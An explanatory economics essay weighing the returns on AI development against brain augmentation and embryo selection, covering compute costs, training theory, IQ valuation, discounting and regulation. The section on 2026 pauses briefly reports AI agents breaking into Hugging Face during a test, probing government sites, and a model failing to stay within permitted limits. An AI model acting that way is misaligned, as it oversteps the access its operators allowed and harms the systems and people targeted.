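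### What could stop the fall in cost

If algorithms stopped improving, prices would fall only as chips improved. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% more computation per dollar each year, computation would take nearly six years to become ten times cheaper. At the 13-fold annual rate that Roodman and Bye measured, prices fall tenfold in about eleven months.

Better chips may help more than that 49% suggests, because running a model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But demand for chips still exceeds supply, which keeps chip prices high.

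Higher electricity prices alone wouldn't make much difference. In the example above, doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of an AI attempt from $18 to $19.80. An electricity shortage would matter more, because companies can't use chips they can't power, and customers would bid up the price of the chips that do have power. Financing seems less likely to run short first, and in a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that it was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

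New capacity also won't lower prices if companies find other uses for it. Epoch AI thinks the data centres being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. But Genewein and colleagues point out that AI companies might use much of the extra computation for their own research, and that attackers and defenders in computer security might each buy more as it gets cheaper.

AI companies could also run short of good training data. Genewein and colleagues think companies may overcome this fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations or by acting in the real world. That should be easiest for work such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It may be much harder where even experts disagree about what a good result looks like.

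For many employers, reliability may matter more than any of these. If AI still fails half of all ten-hour tasks, and each attempt takes five hours to check, an employer saves nothing by using it, even if every attempt is free.

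## Who would earn the returns, and when

The owner of an AI model can rent it out and keep whatever customers pay above the running cost. A company that improves an engineer's brain earns only the price of the treatment, because it can't own the engineer, and the extra salary goes to her.

Economists have studied a similar problem with training. Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, asked who pays for general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist trained in the army can use the same skills at a steel or aircraft company.

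Becker's answer is that the worker pays. Suppose training makes her work worth $10,000 a year more to every employer. Rivals will offer her up to $10,000 more, and her own employer will have to match them or lose her, so an employer that paid for the training would get nothing back. She keeps the whole gain, and usually pays for it by accepting a lower wage while she learns:

wage during training = what she could have produced − full cost of training

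If a trainee could have produced $50,000 of work in a year and her training costs $12,000, she earns $38,000 that year. Becker wrote that a firm that pays for training and then offers less than the market wage would "attract too many trainees and too few trained persons."

A better memory is useful in almost any job, so it is about as general as an investment can be. Suppose a single treatment costs $50,000 and makes an engineer's work worth $10,000 more each year for 30 years. At a 10% discount rate, the gain is worth about $94,000 today. By Becker's reasoning, her employer won't buy the treatment, although she would be wise to buy it herself. But she may not have $50,000, and a bank can't repossess a better memory if she stops repaying a loan.

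A daily pill is less of a problem, because an employer can stop paying for it when she leaves.

Becker's result is bad news for employers but not necessarily for the company selling the treatment. If that company has a patent and no close competitor, it could charge the engineer almost the full $94,000. The owner of an AI model may keep less of the value the model creates if several rivals sell equivalent models.

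### Employers who pay anyway

Employers do sometimes pay to train workers in general skills. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) uses German apprenticeships as an example. Apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and take an outside exam, so most of what they learn is useful to other firms. The table gives the annual cost per apprentice in 1991, in German marks.

| | All firms | Firms with at least 500 employees |
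|---|---|---|
| Full cost of training | 29,573 | 35,692 |
| Value of the apprentice's work | 11,711 | 10,311 |
| Net cost | 17,862 | 25,381 |
| Lowest estimate of net cost | −5,371 | 7,575 |

The lowest estimate ignores trainers who also do other work and assumes that skilled workers produce twice what they earn. Even by that estimate, the largest firms lose money while they train an apprentice. American temporary-work agencies also pay to teach people computer and typing skills without obliging them to stay.

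Acemoglu and Pischke conclude that labour markets must be less competitive than Becker assumed. If rivals can't easily tell how much an engineer has improved, they might offer her only $6,000 more a year when her work is worth $10,000 more. Her employer can then match the offer and keep the other $4,000 a year. If she stays for five years, those gains are worth about $15,000 today, so the employer might buy a $10,000 treatment but not a $50,000 one.

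Loewenstein and Spletzer found that American employers often pay for outside seminars and courses too. Wages rose more with general training that a previous employer had paid for than with training from the current one. That fits the idea that a worker often has to change jobs to collect the full return.

Employers might keep less of the gain from augmentation than from training. A rival employer may struggle to judge what a worker learned on a course, but could easily check whether she had a well-known implant. No employer would pay to improve an embryo in the hope of eventually hiring the adult.

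### Investors who take a share of earnings

Milton Friedman proposed in 1955 that investors could pay for someone's education in return for a share of their later income. An investor could fund the $50,000 treatment in the same way. If the engineer then paid $6,000 a year for 30 years, the payments would be worth about $57,000 today.

The contract would have to take a share of her whole salary, because nobody can tell which part came from the treatment. At a salary of $110,000, $6,000 is about 5.5%. People who expect to earn much more than $110,000 would rather borrow, while those planning to work part-time would be keen to sign. Purdue University offered students income-share contracts from 2016 to 2022.

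These contracts make even less sense for embryo selection, because parents can't sign away a share of their unborn child's salary.

### What an IQ point is worth

In *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, Grosse and Zhou (2021) reviewed studies of how earnings vary with childhood or adolescent test scores. The estimates ranged from 0.5% to 2.5% of earnings for each IQ point. Grosse and Zhou preferred 1.4%, from an American study that adjusted for family background and some aspects of personality.

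They multiplied this by the present value of an average American's lifetime earnings, which is between $759,000 and $935,000 at birth, depending on how fast pay grows. An IQ point is then worth $10,600 to $13,100 in 2016 dollars. This estimate could be too high if people with higher scores also have other useful traits that the study missed. It could be too low because it leaves out unpaid work and the longer lives of people with higher scores.

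The result also depends on the discount rate, which was 3%. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year from age 22 to 65, so that one more IQ point adds $840 a year.

| Discount rate | Value at birth of one more IQ point |
|---|---|
| 3% | $11,000 |
| 5% | $5,300 |
| 10% | $1,100 |

Embryo selection costs roughly $2,400 to $13,600 per IQ point. At a 3% discount rate, it looks worthwhile for parents who already need IVF. At 5%, only the cheapest test looks worthwhile, and at 10%, none do.

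Parents don't receive their children's salaries, however, and may not think like investors. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, who expects interest in any test that would triple a child's chance of getting into MIT. Surveys have also found that many prospective parents are interested.

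Studies of what parents would pay give much lower figures than the earnings studies. Grosse and Zhou cite estimates of $600 and of $1,600 to $2,800 per IQ point. The $600 estimate came from a survey about a pollutant, and many respondents didn't believe that it lowered IQ. Among the few parents who chose a treatment to remove lead from their children's blood, the average was $10,000 a point. A company can do well by selling to the keenest parents, even if most would pay little.

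Patients will pay for an implant that restores speech, and insurers may cover it. Insurers have less reason to cover implants that make healthy customers cleverer, because these do little to reduce the medical bills insurers pay.

A government has a better reason to pay because it already taxes people's earnings. If it collects a quarter of the extra income, an IQ point worth $11,000 to the child is worth $2,750 to the treasury, just enough to cover the cheapest embryo test for parents already having IVF.

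### Benefits that nobody can charge for

Other people may also benefit from someone's better brain. An engineer who designs a safer bridge might get a raise, but she can't charge everyone who crosses it.

Economist William Nordhaus estimated that after the Second World War, American innovators outside farming captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* The estimate covers innovation in general, so it doesn't show whether AI companies would keep a larger share than companies that augment brains.

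Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you* describes research by Garett Jones and W. Joel Schneider on the social value of intelligence. Within a country, one more IQ point predicts about 1% more income. *IQ in the Production Function* (Jones and Schneider, 2010) found the same relationship for immigrants' wages, using the average IQ of each immigrant's home country. But across countries, one more point predicts 6% more income. If higher IQ caused all of that difference, a person would receive only about a sixth of what their extra intelligence was worth to the country.

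That assumption is doubtful. Rich countries have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores, so some of the correlation comes from income's effect on IQ. Many national averages also come from small or unrepresentative samples. There are good reasons to think society gains more from a better brain than its owner does, but the sixfold figure is not very reliable.

### What a long wait costs

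An investor who requires 10% a year would pay about $92,000 today for $1 million due in 25 years. At 5% a year, the same payment is worth about $295,000. A payment of $1 million due in two years is worth $826,000 even at 10%.

Machines could also make the investment worthless before it pays off. If the chance of that is 5% each year, the chance of avoiding it for 25 years is 0.95^25, or about 28%, so the investor who requires a 10% return should pay only $26,000.

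Embryo-screening companies avoid most of this delay because parents pay before the child is born. The delay becomes a problem when a regulator requires proof that a product works before it can be sold.

### What happened with cancer drugs

Makers of cancer drugs usually do have to wait for proof that a drug helps patients live longer before American regulators approve it. That proof takes much less time to get in patients who would otherwise die soon. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used this difference in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* to test whether companies avoid projects with long delays.

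They give the example of two prostate cancer trials. A private company funded one, which tested a treatment for advanced cancer and took three years. The US government's National Cancer Institute funded the other, which tested a treatment for early cancer and took 18 years.

Budish and colleagues then matched a register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom lived for five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom lived that long. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

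Companies might have had other reasons for this pattern, such as a lack of good ideas for treating early cancer. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators often accept changes in blood cell counts as evidence that a drug works. These counts are a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, so trials can be short even when patients live for many years. Among cancers with surrogate endpoints, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials.

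They also found that both private and publicly funded trials became less common as the wait grew, but private trials declined more sharply. All six technologies that regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of these delays. They value that loss at $89 billion.

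The study suggests two reasons for the shortage of private trials. Managers may care too little about distant profits, and a long trial uses up patent time, because the patent clock usually starts soon after a drug is invented in the laboratory, not when sales begin (American Economic Association, *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?*, 2015). The study can't determine which reason matters more.

Others have challenged the evidence. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* objects that the register is a non-random subset of all trials. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* points out that companies sponsor many trials for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, which patients often survive for years. But those cancers are very common, so companies might accept a longer wait for a larger market. That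 objection also compares cancers of different organs, while much of the original evidence compares stages of cancer.

If a regulator required adult test scores as proof that an embryo treatment worked, the developer's 20-year patent would probably expire before the first sale. Starting the patent at the first sale would only partly help, because the profits would still be decades away. At a 10% discount rate, profits of $100 million a year for 20 years are worth about $700 million today if sales begin in two years, but only about $79 million if they begin in 25.

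A surrogate endpoint would shorten the wait, and companies that sell embryo screening already use one informally. They treat a genetic score as evidence of the child's later intelligence, and no regulator requires them to check the score against the person's intelligence in adulthood.

### Rules for changing brains

Drugs for adults avoid the twenty-year wait but are still slow to develop. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of delays in health research, cites estimates of 10 to 17 years from a drug's discovery to its sale.

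In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for particular uses, nearly always to treat or prevent a disease. The law allows other uses, and the FDA approved Botox for frown lines in 2002. But regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, and a side effect that a patient with narcolepsy might tolerate is much harder to justify in an office worker who wants to concentrate.

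Doctors can prescribe an approved drug to healthy people. The manufacturer profits from those sales, though it can't advertise the drug for a use the FDA hasn't approved. A brain implant has to meet a higher standard, because surgery can injure a healthy customer.

*New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries have laws against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The US Congress has used spending laws since 2015 to stop the FDA from considering applications for trials of this practice.

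In July 2026 Japan passed a law against altering babies to suit their parents' preferences, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) describes it. Japan had already banned the practice but had no penalty for transferring an edited embryo to the womb. Criminal penalties will apply from 24 July 2027, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*, but laboratory research can continue under government supervision.

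Editing is also getting more precise. Hunt describes two new studies of base editing in human embryos. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Scientists still see major obstacles to using it safely. If they overcome these obstacles, some governments may allow editing to prevent disease, but that wouldn't automatically allow editing for intelligence.

The rules on screening embryos vary more. British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions, so they can't offer selection for IQ. No federal law in the United States prevents clinics from offering it. A company can therefore sell embryo selection to Americans today, but the law would have to change before it could sell embryo editing.

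### Rules for AI, and the pauses of 2026

By October 2026 no major country required a company to prove that a general AI model was safe before training it. Several governments had weaker rules, or plans for them:

- The European Union postponed duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
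- New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that nobody can legally enforce.

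AI companies nevertheless slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

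In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

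Delays like these are expensive mainly because models go out of date. Suppose a model would earn $10 billion over the year before a rival overtakes it. If a pause delays its release by two months but doesn't delay the rival's, the company loses about $1.7 billion. If the company could still earn the full $10 billion two months later, the delay would cost only about $160 million at a 10% discount rate. Companies would therefore lose much less if they all paused together.

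These sums are large, but the waits are short. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November, only weeks after the cancelled model was due to be released.

### How strict AI limits would have to be

Much longer delays to AI could change which technology investors prefer. Suppose the same investment pays off in two years for an AI project and 25 years for a brain project, and investors require a 10% annual return. The table shows how many years of extra delay to the AI project would make the two equally attractive.

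| Payoff from the brain project | Extra delay to the AI project |
|---|---|
| the same as the AI project | 23 years |
| twice as large | 16 years |
| five times as large | 6 years |
| ten times as large | none |

The last row shows that a big enough payoff can make up for a very long wait, though nobody has shown that augmentation offers such a payoff. An adult treatment that paid off in 12 years could compete with AI more easily, since a ten-year delay to AI would be enough if the payoffs were equal.

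Strict limits would also reduce the risk that machines make augmentation worthless. In the earlier example, removing the 5% annual risk would raise the value of the $1 million payment from $26,000 to $92,000. But investors would have to believe that the limits would last all 25 years, through several changes of government.

A ban on AGI alone might not send much money to brain research. Investors could still fund narrower AI tools that write code or prepare tax returns, and those tools would be profitable much sooner than brain research. If only one country restricted those tools too, companies could build them elsewhere. Embryo editing would also remain illegal in many places, even if AI rules became stricter.

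To change the ranking, governments would therefore probably have to restrict much more than AGI, in all the main countries that could build it, for at least a decade. The rules of 2026 are far less restrictive than that.

### The case for public or charitable money

Some supporters of strong augmentation, meaning gains far beyond the ordinary human range, think the market won't provide it. They point out that the medical uses implant companies are pursuing need at most a few thousand electrodes.

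More electrodes make an implant harder to develop and get approved, but don't necessarily help the patient much more. One advocate thinks a major boost to reasoning would need hundreds of millions of connections, and probably cables and cooling pipes passing through the skull. Regulators and insurers would be unlikely to accept such an implant for a healthy person. Merge Labs has more ambitious plans, but its approach may be decades away.

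Companies could still discover something useful for healthy people while treating patients. But if the medical market won't pay for improvements beyond a few thousand electrodes, someone else may have to fund them.

Genetic methods face a different objection, that AGI will probably arrive before the children grow up. Advocates reply that nobody should be so confident about when AGI will come, because today's models may have learned mostly by copying the results of human reasoning and may still be unable to form good new ideas. Advocates also doubt that augmenting adults would be much quicker, since every experiment could take months or years and researchers don't yet know what to try. For genetic methods, researchers already have data from large numbers of living people.

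Their most interesting reply uses probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives, and that highly intelligent people could prevent the catastrophe it would otherwise cause. If funding brought those people forward from 50 years away to 40, it would make a difference whenever AGI arrived between those dates. The chance of that is

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. With a 10% annual chance of AGI, it is still about 1 point.

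The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AGI would otherwise be disastrous and that cleverer people could stop it. Even then, it gives donors, but not investors, a reason to fund augmentation, because nobody can charge the public for a 5-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. If AGI would wipe out the investment, $1 million due in 40 years is worth less than $3,000 today to an investor who requires a 10% annual return and faces the same 5% annual risk.

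A sceptic could accept the economic argument and still oppose the project because the first enhanced children might not start work for 35 to 50 years, and producing them in very large numbers might require both artificial wombs and better genetic methods.

The enhanced people might also be untrustworthy. They could be selfish or hungry for power, as ordinary people sometimes are, and developers couldn't inspect their thoughts, restore an earlier version or test thousands of copies. These are serious doubts about relying on a small, very powerful group, but they matter much less for a treatment that makes millions of people slightly better at their jobs.

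Charitable work on the genetic methods has begun on a small scale. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, California, which the non-profit Berkeley Genomics Project organised partly to get investors talking to companies. Three start-ups had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies, but one, Manhattan Genomics, has closed after a conflict between its founders.

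Governments have far more money than these donors and could tax the people they helped. They already fund some research that companies avoid, such as the 18-year prostate cancer trial. But many would first have to legalise embryo editing, which Japan has just made a crime.
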